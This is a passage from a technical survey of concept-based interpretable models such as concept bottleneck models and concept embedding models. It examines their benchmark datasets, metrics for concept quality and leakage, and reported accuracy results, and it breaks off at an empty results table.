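For their 2022 tests of the CEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made each combination of the eight most evenly split attributes a class, giving 2⁸ = 256 classes. They gave the models only six of the eight attributes as concepts. If the two withheld attributes were evenly split and unrelated to the rest, the true values of the other six would leave four equally likely classes for each face, so the best possible accuracy from the concepts alone would be 25%. They also kept only every twelfth image and shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time.

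Kalampalikis and colleagues instead used seven attributes, including "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open", to predict whether the person is smiling. A label predictor given the true attribute values was 84.5% accurate. Both tasks appear in results tables as "CelebA", although 30% accuracy would be worse than guessing on the smiling task and excellent on the other.

### Complete and incomplete clothing

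FashionMNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures in ten classes of clothing and accessories, comes with no concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues added eight from a hierarchy of product categories. Two are broad ("clothes" and "goods") and six are narrower ("tops", "bottoms", "dresses", "outers", "accessories" and "shoes").

Those eight concepts single out only four classes: trousers, dresses, coats and bags. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the values "clothes" and "tops", and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots all have "goods" and "shoes". The classes are equally common, so a label predictor with perfect concepts gets four classes entirely right and can do no better than one in three on the other six:

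(4 × 1 + 6 × 1/3) / 10 = 60%.

The true-concept baseline scored exactly that. Kalampalikis and colleagues then added three concepts for the season in which people wear an item: summer, winter and the mild seasons. These separate the three tops from one another and the three kinds of shoe from one another, and the baseline's score rose to 100%.

Both versions have the same images and labels, so a change in a model's results comes from the concepts. On the eight-concept version, a model without a side-channel must be leaking if it scores clearly above 60%, and a model with a side-channel should use it mainly for tops and shoes. CUB doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because removing some of its attributes leaves an unknown amount of overlap among its 200 species.

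The weakness of this test is that each concept is determined by the class, as in CUB, and that one of them, season, cannot be seen in a picture of a shirt. FashionMNIST is therefore useful for studying how missing concepts affect models, but poorly suited to measuring how well models detect concepts in images.

### XOR, Trigonometry and Dot

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also created three small tasks with error-free concept labels and a known rule. Each task has 3,000 examples, each consisting of a few numbers.

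- In XOR, the input is two numbers between 0 and 1. Each concept records whether one of them exceeds 0.5, and the label is 1 if exactly one concept is present.
- In Trigonometry, three hidden numbers h₁, h₂ and h₃ come from a normal distribution centred on zero. The input is seven values computed from them, such as sin(h₁) + h₁. The concepts record whether each hidden number is positive, and the label records whether h₁ + h₂ is positive.
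- In Dot, the hidden quantities are two random arrows v₁ and v₂ in a plane, and the input is their sum and their difference. Each concept records whether one arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow. The label records whether v₁ and v₂ point roughly the same way as each other, meaning less than 90 degrees apart.

All the models had a linear label predictor. The table gives their task accuracy in 2022, next to the best accuracy that any label predictor could expect from the true concepts, which follows from the definitions:

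| Task | Ceiling with true concepts | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Trigonometry | 75% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Dot | 75% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.6% |

XOR tests the label predictor in isolation. Both CBMs do no better than guessing, even though the concepts are complete and easy to detect, because a linear layer cannot express the rule. Replacing that layer with a small nonlinear network could let a CBM solve the task. The CEM succeeds because its backbone can compute the label and encode it in the concept vectors, which have 128 entries per concept for an input of two numbers. Its 99% accuracy is evidence of ample capacity, but doesn't show whether the model uses the concepts to reach its answer.

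The concepts in Trigonometry record the signs of h₁ and h₂ but not their sizes. When the signs match, which happens half the time, they determine the label. When they differ, the label depends on which number is larger in absolute value, so a model that knows only the signs has to guess and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore limited to 50% + 25% = 75%. The hard CBM scores close to this. The soft CBM scores 98.4%, which is only possible through leakage, since a concept score of 0.99 can mean "far above zero" where 0.6 means "just above zero". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present the task as showing that soft scores generalise better than hard ones, but it demonstrates leakage equally well.

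Dot was designed to show the advantage of vectors over single scores, but part of the 49-point gap comes from the CBM's linear label predictor. The concepts record only which half of the plane each arrow lies in, which is not enough to determine the label in every case. The best guess from them depends on whether the two arrows lie in the same half. This has the same form as XOR, so a linear layer cannot compute it. A CBM with a nonlinear label predictor could reach about 75% accuracy, and an argument for embeddings based on Dot needs such a CBM as a control.

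### Medical images

In medicine, correcting a concept has a plausible purpose, and experts usually supply the labels. The datasets have their own gaps, though.

OAI, the knee x-ray collection from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, covers 4,172 patients and labels each x-ray separately. Two radiologists read the grade and the narrowing of the joint, and followed a procedure for settling important disagreements. A single reader scored the other findings, and only for patients who had reached grade 2, the usual threshold for arthritis, in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in entering zeros for everyone else. Most x-rays of grade 0 then had the same concepts as those of grade 1, so they merged the two grades. They also cut the 18 findings to 10 by dropping those absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, because including these rare findings had made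 the predicted grade less accurate.

The choices behind the OAI task are reasonable, but they partly shaped it to fit its concepts. Researchers also looked for bone spurs only in patients with arthritis in at least one knee, so a recorded spur reveals that the patient had arthritis. OAI is therefore a favourable case for CBMs, which do well on it.

OAI covers one disease, as do the melanoma datasets Derm7pt and PH2. PH2 has only 200 images. Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) built *SkinCon* to provide concepts that apply across many skin diseases. Two dermatologists chose 48 terms from standard dermatology vocabulary, such as "plaque" (a broad, slightly raised patch) and "ulcer", and one of them labelled 3,230 photographs. Only 22 of the 48 concepts have at least 50 images, so many papers that use SkinCon can test fewer than half of its concepts.

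Independent dermatologists agreed with the labels 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of label quality than it seems. In a sample of 323 images, concepts were marked present 1,082 times, or about 3.4 of the 48 concepts per image. If the 94% counts every image-concept pair, marking every concept absent would have given about 93% agreement.

SkinCon's most useful feature is a second set of 656 photographs with the same concept labels, from a collection in which biopsies confirmed every diagnosis and skin tones are roughly balanced. Researchers can use it to test a model outside its training data and compare results across skin tones. Daneshjou and colleagues did this with a 22-concept bottleneck trained on top of an existing skin cancer classifier. The bottleneck model's AUC for telling malignant from benign was 0.727 on medium skin tones but 0.542 on the darkest, barely above the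 0.5 expected from guessing. The original classifier scored 0.632 and 0.528 on the same groups.

CheXpert is far larger, with 224,316 chest x-rays, but many entries for its 14 findings are "not mentioned". Benchmark designers must either drop those entries or count the findings as absent, and the two choices produce different concept labels.

### Restaurant reviews

CEBaB is the only text dataset among the ten most used. Its concepts are food, service, ambiance and noise, and its target label is a rating from one to five stars. Each concept is labeled positive, negative or unknown based on what the review implies, so the concept labels must be recoded to fit the present-or-absent format. By the counts in *CEBaB* (2022), 19% of the food labels and 62% of the noise labels are unknown.

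Unlike the image datasets in the table, CEBaB also includes pairs of texts written to differ in one aspect. People rewrote reviews to change that aspect and leave the others alone, which produced nearly 9,800 pairs. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the same change to service raised it by 0.98. A researcher can run a model on both texts of a pair and check whether its prediction moves by a similar amount. An ordinary intervention edits the concept score inside the model, so it cannot test whether the concept predictor detects a real change in the input.

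### Which combination tests which claim

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* uses CUB, CelebA and AwA2, a common combination. CUB and AwA2 share the same main flaw, which is that a model can do well by recognising the animal and filling in its usual attributes. Testing on both therefore adds little assurance that the model reads concepts from the image. CelebA adds image-level labels, but each team invents its own task, so results from different papers may not be comparable. All three datasets consist of photographs for which correcting a concept has little practical use.

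The best choice of dataset depends on the claim being tested. The two versions of FashionMNIST give the clearest evidence on whether a design can handle missing concepts. CelebA with hidden attributes is a useful second check because its concepts come from labels on individual photographs. Testing a claim about a more expressive label predictor, such as the DCR's rules, requires XOR. Checking for leakage requires a task with a known ceiling, either Trigonometry or the eight-concept FashionMNIST. CUB is unsuitable for this because its ceiling is 100%.

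Testing whether a model finds concepts in an image requires labels made for that individual image, as in OAI, SkinCon or CUB's original annotations. The medical datasets are also the natural choice for testing whether correcting a model's concept predictions would help someone make a decision. Testing whether a design works beyond images requires a dataset such as CEBaB.

A paper limited to three datasets would cover more of these questions with CUB, OAI and the FashionMNIST pair than with birds, animals and faces. None of these datasets can show whether errors come from a weak model or bad annotations, because their true concept values aren't known well enough. The generators of Skirzyński and colleagues can show this because they draw robots and Sudoku boards from a known rule, but they depict a much simpler world.

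## How are accuracy, precision and the quality of concepts measured?

Researchers evaluate concepts by counting how often the model's yes-or-no predictions match the annotations, and by examining the scores or vectors behind those predictions for information that doesn't belong there. The counts are easy to compute, but the most common one, concept accuracy, can be high for a model that has learned nothing about a rare concept.

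### Counting right and wrong answers

Task accuracy is the share of inputs that a model labels correctly. It should be compared with the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% on a balanced two-class task and 0.5% on CUB, which has 200 classes. Accuracy also varies between training runs. For their 2022 CEM paper, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained each model on CUB five times, and the 95% interval for the hybrid CBM ran from 64.3% to 77.7%. The average accuracies of the hard CBM, the soft CBM, the CEM and the black-box baseline all fell inside that interval, so a single run of the hybrid could have placed it almost anywhere in the ranking.

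Concept accuracy is the share of image-concept pairs that the model labels correctly. Most models output a probability for each concept, so the evaluator first picks a threshold, usually 0.5, and counts a concept as present if its probability is above it.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 bird photographs show a hooked beak. A model flags 40 photographs, and 20 of those flags are right:

| | Hooked beak | No hooked beak |
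|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 930 |

The model is right on 950 of 1,000 photographs, so its accuracy is 95%. A model that never flags a hooked beak would have the same accuracy, because only 50 of the photographs show one.

Precision and recall distinguish the two models. Precision is the share of flagged photographs that show the concept, here 20/40 = 50%. Recall is the share of photographs with the concept that the model flags, here 20/50 = 40%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.44. The model that never flags anything has a recall of 0 and, by convention, an F1 of 0. Precision matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a reported concept, and recall to someone worried about missing one, such as a radiologist looking for bone spurs.

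All three depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. It measures how well the scores rank the images, as the chance that a random photograph with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. With the same 40 flags as above, the AUC could reach 0.99 if the 30 missed beaks scored just below the threshold, ahead of all the other unflagged photographs, and a lower threshold would then catch most of them. If they scored lowest of all, the AUC could be as low as 0.39. F1 would be the same in both cases, because it describes the answers a user sees.

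*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) uses AUC because accuracy is unsuitable for rare concepts and because some of its models output similarity scores, which have no natural threshold. But a model with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the images it flags. For example, if 50 of 1,000 photographs show a hooked beak, a model that flags 45 of them and 95 of the other 950 has an AUC of 0.90, calculated from these flags alone, but only 32% of its flags are correct.

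Debole and colleagues report average AUCs as low as 0.17 on computer-generated shapes, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores. Either the scores are reversed or the AUC was calculated differently from usual, so these figures are hard to compare with AUCs from other papers. Debole and colleagues suggest that poor concept annotations are the cause, but random annotation errors would pull the AUC towards 0.5, whereas reversing every score would turn 0.17 into 0.83.

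### Averaging over concepts

A benchmark needs one number for all k concepts. It can either compute the measure for each concept and average the results, or pool all image-concept pairs and compute the measure once. The two methods give the same accuracy if every image has a label for every concept, but their results can differ widely for the other measures.

Add a second concept, "black wings", which is present in 500 of the 1,000 photographs. The model flags 500 and is right on 450.

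| | Hooked beak | Black wings | Average over concepts | All pairs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 50% | 90% | 70% | 87% |
| Recall | 40% | 90% | 65% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Pooling lets common concepts dominate the score, which hides the model's poor performance on beaks. Averaging gives rare and common concepts equal weight, but a rare concept's score may be based on only a few images and so vary more between test sets.

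Pooling is especially misleading for AUC. A model could ignore the photograph and always output 0.05 for "hooked beak" and 0.5 for "black wings", the overall frequency of each. Its AUC would be 0.5 for either concept alone but 0.78 when the two are pooled, because most cases where a concept is present involve black wings and most cases where one is absent involve hooked beaks.

"Macro" can also refer to either of two averages, one over concepts and one over the two answers "present" and "absent". For the hooked beak, averaging over the two answers raises precision from 50% to 73% and recall from 40% to 69%, because the model is nearly always right when it doesn't flag a hooked beak. A paper that reports macro precision should say which average it used.

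### When every concept has to be right

A model can predict each concept accurately and still often get at least one concept wrong in an image. If a model gets each of 27 concepts right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 27 right on 0.99²⁷ = 76% of images. Twenty-seven is a realistic number, since Kalampalikis and colleagues sort CUB's attributes into 27 groups and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues sort them into 28.

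Errors are rarely independent, and the same 99% average concept accuracy can correspond to different shares of images with every concept right. If no image contained more than one error, 27% of images would contain one and the other 73% would have every concept right. If the errors were concentrated in as few images as possible, that share would be 99%. A benchmark meant to assess complete explanations should therefore report the share of images with every concept right.

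The gap is wider for longer lists. The joint CBM of Koh and colleagues got 3.1% of CUB's 112 attributes wrong, or about 3.5 per bird. If its errors were independent, it would have got every attribute right for only 3% of birds, yet it named the species correctly for 80%. Either the errors clustered in the same birds or the label predictor could still name the species with a few attributes wrong. Clustering is likely on CUB because all birds of a species share the same attribute labels, so a model that mistakes the species will tend to get many attributes wrong.

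The damage from concept errors also depends on how many concepts the label predictor uses. If a DCR rule uses three concepts, each predicted correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are correct in 97% of cases. A linear layer uses every concept, but a single error may not change which class scores highest.

### Looking behind the scores

Two models can give the same yes-or-no answers about concepts and still pass very different information to the label predictor. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two soft CBMs on images of coloured 3D shapes, giving the concepts ten times as much weight in one as in the other. Both had a concept accuracy, F1 and AUC of 100%. When the researchers set every concept to its true value, the model with the higher concept weight was as accurate as a label predictor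 trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 points less accurate. Its label predictor had learned to rely on small differences between scores that all meant "present".

Four measures test representations more closely. A representation here is what the model computes for one concept, such as a score in a CBM or a vector in a CEM.

| Measure | What it tests | Ideal value | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
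| Concept alignment score | whether images with similar representations agree on the concept | 1 | repeated clustering of the test images |
| Oracle impurity score | whether one concept's representation predicts the other concepts as well as its true value does | 0 | about k² small networks |
| Niche impurity score | whether a concept is predictable from representations that should be unrelated to it | 0.5 | one small network |
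| DCI disentanglement | whether each learned concept helps predict only one true concept | 1 | decision trees for each concept |

All four measures need annotated concepts, and none uses the label, so they cannot directly measure how much information about the label has leaked into a concept. They also do not evaluate the label predictor. In the DCR experiments with annotated concepts, a CEM supplied the representations, so any of these measures would give the DCR and that CEM the same value, however good the DCR's rules were.

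### The concept alignment score

Concept accuracy tests the probability that a CEM displays, but the CEM's label predictor reads vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the concept alignment score, or CAS, to test those vectors. For one concept, the calculation groups the test images into clusters with similar representations. It then checks whether each cluster contains only images with the concept or only images without it. The homogeneity of a clustering is

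h = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C).

H(C) is the entropy of the true concept, meaning the uncertainty about whether a random image has it, and H(C | Π) is the uncertainty that remains once the image's cluster is known. The score h is 1 if knowing the cluster fully determines whether an image has the concept, and 0 if it provides no information about this.

Suppose half the images show a striped chest, and the images fall into two equal clusters, one with 90% striped chests and the other with 10%. Clustering reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so h = 0.53. Labelling each cluster by its majority would be correct for 90% of the images, so CAS values should not be read as accuracies.

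The full score averages h over all concepts and over every number of clusters from 2 to the number of test images. To save time, the researchers increased the number of clusters in steps of 50. The score applies to both single numbers and vectors, so it can compare CBMs, hybrids, CEMs and networks trained without concepts.

Averaging over so many clusterings gives the score a high baseline. When there are as many clusters as images, every cluster holds one image and is perfectly homogeneous, whatever the representation. With clusters of equal size, a representation unrelated to the concept would average about 0.49 if the concept were present in half the images and about 0.63 if it were present in 5% of them. A score of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence that a representation captures the concept.

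The results on CUB show a second problem:

| CAS in 2022 | Black box | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 57.3% | 93.4% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 96.0% |
| CUB | 82.1% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 71.7% | 74.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

On CUB, a black-box network trained without concept labels scored slightly higher than both ordinary CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this happened because some attributes occur only in certain species. A network trained to recognise species groups birds of the same species together, so it also groups birds that share attributes. On CelebA, where attributes vary more evenly across classes, the black box scored lowest. The CEM's lead on CUB is therefore weak evidence that its vectors capture attributes, and its lead on CelebA is better evidence.

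The comparison with hybrid models is also lopsided, because the researchers counted a hybrid's extra numbers, which all concepts share, as part of each concept's representation. On Dot, each representation contains 254 shared numbers and one score for the concept itself. Clusters of these representations will mostly reflect the shared numbers, so the hybrids' low score partly follows from how the researchers defined the representation.

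Finally, CAS does not penalise extra information. In plots of the CEM's vectors for "white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two clear groups, and birds of the same species formed smaller groups within them. The birds in each smaller group all have the same label for white wings, so these groups don't lower the score, even though the vector also carries information about species.

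### The oracle impurity score

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) introduces two measures to detect whether a concept's score contains extra information about other concepts. One of them, the oracle impurity score (OIS), accounts for the fact that true concepts are often correlated. If furry animals usually have tails, a score for "fur" will also help predict "tail". The "fur" score is impure only if it predicts tails better than the true value of "fur" would.

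The calculation has three steps:

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small network to predict the true value of j from the model's representation of i. Record its AUC on held-out images as π_ij.
2. Do the same with the true value of concept i in place of its representation. Call this AUC π*_ij. These values form the "oracle".
3. Combine the differences: OIS = (2/k) × √(Σ_ij (π_ij − π*_ij)²).

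This equals twice the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two sets of AUCs. Zero means that they match exactly, and the maximum is 1.

Take two concepts, fur and tail, that are each present in half the images and independent of each other. The true value of either then predicts the other with an AUC of 0.5. Suppose the AUCs are:

| Input to the small network | Predicting fur | Predicting tail |
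|---|---|---|
| The model's fur score | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| The model's tail score | 0.70 | 0.97 |

The OIS is √(0.02² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.03²) = 0.36, and nearly all of it comes from the two scores predicting each other's concepts. If fur and tail were correlated, so that the true value of either predicted the other with an AUC of 0.80, the same model's OIS would be only 0.11. The model's AUC of 0.80 would then match that of the true values and no longer count as impurity, and its AUC of 0.70 would count only as a shortfall of 0.10.

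As this example shows, a gap in either direction raises the score. The OIS goes up when a model leaks information about other concepts, fails to reproduce a real correlation, or predicts the concept itself badly. The individual gaps are worth publishing along with the total, because the total alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the OIS on artificial scores for five mildly correlated concepts. In the "pure" version, scores were random, between 0.95 and 1 for a present concept and between 0 and 0.05 for an absent one. In the "impure" version, they divided each range into 16 slices and chose the slice according to the true values of the other four concepts. Any sensible threshold gives perfect concept accuracy for both versions, but the OIS rose from 4.7% for the pure scores to 22.6% for the impure ones.

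The OIS captured only part of the hidden information, though. One impure score is enough to work out all five concepts, and a perfect predictor using those scores would have produced an OIS of about 75%. The small networks, with 32 hidden units each, evidently missed much of this information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that larger networks barely changed the result for two trained CBMs, which suggests that information is less finely encoded in real models. Still, a low OIS shows only that these particular networks recovered little information.

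The measure detected a realistic fault in another experiment. The researchers gave training images of simple shapes a background colour that matched the class 75% of the time. On clean test images, a CBM trained on this data recognised the concepts about as well as an ordinary CBM but predicted the labels poorly, even though the concepts fully determined them. Its impurity scores were markedly higher, which is consistent with its concept scores also encoding the background.

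The OIS works with vectors as well as single scores, and *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) applied it to CEMs. It has two problems with large concept sets. First, it takes a lot of computation, since CUB's 112 attributes require about 12,500 small networks, and as many again for the oracle. Second, severe impurity in one concept barely raises the score. If the representation of one of 112 independent concepts perfectly predicted all the others, and the other representations were pure, the OIS would be only 0.09.

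Parisini and colleagues raise more serious doubts about the OIS, which varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks. It was also well above zero for hard CBMs, and about as high as for models with substantial leakage. They count this as a failure, since a hard CBM by construction cannot leak. That judgement is slightly too harsh, because a hard CBM can still confuse related concepts, and its rounded errors would then carry information about them. But if the OIS cannot distinguish confusion from leakage, it is a poor way to rank hard models against soft ones.

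OIS is not always calculated with the same formula. Debole and colleagues replaced the AUCs with importance values from a model such as a random forest and left out the square root, so their OIS values are not comparable with those from the original definition.

### The niche impurity score

Information about a concept can also be spread over many representations, each of which is only weakly predictive alone. The niche impurity score (NIS) tests for this. It measures how strongly each representation correlates with a true concept, using the most strongly correlated entry if the representation is a vector. The representations above a chosen correlation β form the concept's "niche". A small network then predicts the concept from the representations outside the niche. The NIS is the average of the resulting AUCs over all concepts and over values of β from 0 to 1.

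A niche impurity score (NIS) of 0.5 means the representations outside the niche are useless for predicting the concept, and a score of 1 means they predict it perfectly. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still reports both impurity scores and treats an NIS of 0.5 as the absence of impurity.

A pure model can have an NIS well above 0.5. The artificial "pure" scores described above had an NIS of 0.66, against 0.72 for the impure version, because the five concepts were correlated and four of them helped to predict the fifth. The OIS allows for this by subtracting an oracle's scores, but the NIS does not. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call both measures robust to correlated concepts because the ranking of models stayed the same when they added correlations. A stable ranking supports comparing models on one dataset, but not comparing an NIS from CUB with one from CelebA.

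Ordinary prediction errors raise the NIS too. Suppose all concepts are independent, and each score has a correlation of 0.8 with its own true concept and an AUC of 0.95. For every β above 0.8, the concept's own score falls outside its niche, and the network can use it to predict the concept. The NIS is then about 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59, even though no score contains information about another concept. Parisini and colleagues found very high NIS values for hard CBMs, and in their experiments the NIS tended to fall as leakage rose. A benchmark that can include only one of the two impurity scores should use the OIS.

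### DCI disentanglement

The third family of measures comes from research on disentanglement, which tries to make each number inside a network correspond to one independent property of the input. In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI, which measures disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Disentanglement is high if each learned number captures only one property. Completeness is high if each property needs only one number. This is unrelated to the completeness of a concept set, which is whether the concepts determine the label. Informativeness is how well the numbers together predict the properties. *DCI-ES* (2022) points out that informativeness depends on the capacity of the model used for the prediction.

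Comparisons of concept-based models mostly use the first part. The evaluator trains a model, often a random forest or, as in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), gradient-boosted trees, to predict each true concept from all the learned ones. These models report how important each input was. Let R_ij be the importance of learned concept i for predicting true concept j, and turn each row into shares that add up to 1:

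P_ij = R_ij / Σ_l R_il.

The score for learned concept i is one minus the entropy of its shares, with logarithms to base k:

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_k P_ij.

The overall score is the average of the D_i, weighted by each learned concept's total importance. With four true concepts, a learned concept scores 1 if it matters for only one of them, 0.5 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all four.

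The base of the logarithm makes the score depend on the number of concepts. With 112 concepts, a learned concept split equally between two true ones scores 0.85 instead of 0.5. A higher DCI on CUB than on a dataset with few concepts therefore isn't evidence that the concepts are cleaner.

The entropy formula also penalises small, scattered importances heavily. With four concepts, a share of 0.7 for the right one and 0.1 for each of the others gives a score of only 0.32. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects that a learned number deserves a high score if it reflects one property well and all others equally poorly, and it constructs such a case where DCI is only 0.6.

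Correlation between concepts can lower the score even when the model predicts the penalised concept correctly. Suppose "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" usually occur together, and a model detects the first reliably but the second poorly. The trees will then also use the model's output for "mainly yellow" to predict whether the bird has a yellow crown. "Mainly yellow" loses points because its output is important for two true concepts.

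DCI can also miss impurity almost completely. For the artificial scores with the hidden code, it fell only from 99.99% to 99.50%, probably because each concept's own score already predicted it perfectly, so the trees gained nothing from the same information hidden in the other scores. If so, DCI is least sensitive to impurity when concept accuracy is highest, which is when a benchmark most needs a second measure. Debole and colleagues found that DCI generally rose with concept AUC across their models, so it added less information than a separate measure might.

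The standard formula also requires one number per concept. It works for comparing different kinds of CBM, but a CEM represents each concept as a vector, so the evaluator must first decide how to combine the importances of the vector's entries. Evaluators who combine them differently will get different scores.

### Whether the model looked in the right place

None of these measures shows which part of the image a concept's score depends on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tested this with networks of different depths trained on images containing two objects. In some of the networks, features outside a concept's own region influenced its score much more than in others. The OIS and NIS indicated no problem in any of them, because both compare the scores only with the true concepts.

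The same problem affects probes used to detect concepts inside ordinary networks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that these probes often reach high accuracy by relying heavily on features that merely tend to occur with the concept. On CUB, a model could likewise infer "striped chest" from the beak and still match the species-wide labels. Detecting this requires a different test, such as altering the image outside the chest and checking whether the "striped chest" score stays the same.

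## How accurate is each design across datasets?

Almost every paper on concept-based models reports task accuracy, and most also report concept accuracy, so these two measures allow the widest comparison of designs. The early results come from papers that each introduced a new design and chose the tasks and baselines for testing it. More recent papers test many designs side by side, and the designs' rankings change from one dataset to the next.

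### The original results, 2020 to 2023

The CBM lost to the black-box baseline on one of its two original datasets and beat it on the other. On the birds, the best CBM's error was 2.4 points higher than the ordinary network's, a gap well outside the variation between runs. For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues had the models predict a grade from 0 to 3. They measured the root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true values:

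| Model (2020) | Error in the grade | Error in the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.529 ± 0.004 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.527 ± 0.004 |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.543 ± 0.014 |
| Black-box baseline | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.680 ± 0.038 (by probe) |
| Network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 ± 0.010 | not reported |

The margins for the grade are two standard deviations across runs. The sequential and joint CBMs clearly beat the black box, but not the network that learned concepts as a side task without a bottleneck. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on the concepts rather than from the bottleneck. The sequential CBM also needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the black box trained on all of them. Koh and colleagues found no comparable reduction on the birds.

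They offer a partial explanation from a simplified case, in which the concepts are a noisy linear function of the input and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. Let the input have d dimensions, let there be k concepts, and let σ_C² and σ_Y² be the noise variances of the concepts and the label. Excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With a very large training set, the excess error of an independent CBM, divided by that of a regression straight from input to label, is at most

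((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 100 input dimensions and nine times as much noise in the label as in the concepts, this is (0.1 × 9 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.19, so the CBM has less than a fifth of the excess error. The guaranteed advantage shrinks as the concepts become noisier or more numerous. It also depends on the assumption that the concepts contain all the information the input has about the label, which is close to true for the x-rays and false for many other tasks.

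The ranking on the bird dataset reversed when Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds. They pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The black box had a species error rate of 62.7%, while the three CBMs had error rates between 48.2% and 49.6%. Each attribute occurs in many species and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting it.

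The CEM's clearest wins over ordinary CBMs in 2022 were on XOR and Dot, where the CBMs' linear label predictor could not express the rule. On photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave every model the same kind of backbone, a ResNet-34, and found smaller differences:

| Task accuracy (2022), with 95% interval | CUB | CelebA, 256 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box baseline | 73.4% (71.8–74.7) | 26.8% (25.9–27.8) |
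| Hard CBM | 67.1% (65.3–68.6) | 24.2% |
| Soft CBM | 73.0% (70.4–76.3) | 25.1% (24.4–25.8) |
| Hybrid CBM | 70.7% (64.3–77.7) | 30.2% (29.1–31.4) |
| CEM | 77.1% (75.9–78.1) | 30.6% (29.6–31.7) |

On CUB, the CEM's accuracy interval lies above those of the black box and the hard CBM but overlaps those of the soft and hybrid CBMs. On CelebA, the CEM and the hybrid CBM are equally accurate, and both are more accurate than the other models. All the concept-based models have similar concept accuracy.

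The CEM's 6-point lead over the hybrid on CUB is weaker evidence for using one vector per concept than it appears. With only 28 of the 112 attributes, the hybrid reached 77.2% and the CEM 76.8%. The hybrid did better with a quarter of the concepts than with all of them, which suggests that unstable training caused its low average on the full set. Its extra numbers can apparently support about the same accuracy as the CEM's vectors.

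Surprisingly, the CEM and the hybrid beat the black box on CelebA, probably because training data is scarce. The task has 256 classes and roughly 12,000 training images, or fewer than 50 per class on average. The black box trains on 256 unrelated labels, while the other models also train on concept labels, which indicate which classes share attributes.

The DCR's 2023 results are harder to compare with those of the other designs because Barbiero and colleagues tested it mainly against other classifiers fitted to the output of a trained CEM, such as logistic regression and decision trees. They ran each classifier once on the concept scores and once on the vectors. The DCR beat the readable versions, which use only the scores, by up to about 25% in AUC, with the largest gains on Dot and CelebA. Most of the logistic regressions and trees also improved when given the vectors, so at least part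 of the DCR's gain comes from the extra information and not from the rules.

The CelebA task was also unusual because the models were trained on the three most common attributes and tested on the third, fourth and fifth, so two of the three test concepts were new. The DCR can accept new concepts because it processes every concept's vector with the same small networks. The other classifiers require fixed inputs and did little better than guessing. This result shows an advantage of the DCR, but it has little bearing on accuracy when the training and test concepts are the same.

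In adding two handwritten digits, the DCR reached 97.4% accuracy, against 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition. The DCR had to learn the rules, and it had no labels for the individual digits. Barbiero and colleagues also tested it on predicting which of 4,337 molecules cause mutations. The molecules had no annotated concepts, so they used as concepts 30 clusters that an algorithm found inside a trained network. Their accuracy comparison does not include CUB, the most widely used dataset.

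### Nine models on a shared backbone

Kalampalikis and colleagues ran nine concept-based models under much more uniform conditions. For each dataset, they fine-tuned one backbone and froze it, so every model received the same image features. The backbone was a small convolutional network for FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 for CUB and CelebA. They trained each model five times and added two baselines, a black box and a linear label predictor that reads the true concepts. Their CelebA task is to predict a smile from seven attributes, and they use two versions of FashionMNIST, an incomplete one with 8 concepts and a complete one with 11.

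Task accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs, was:

| Model | FashionMNIST, 8 concepts | FashionMNIST, 11 concepts | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
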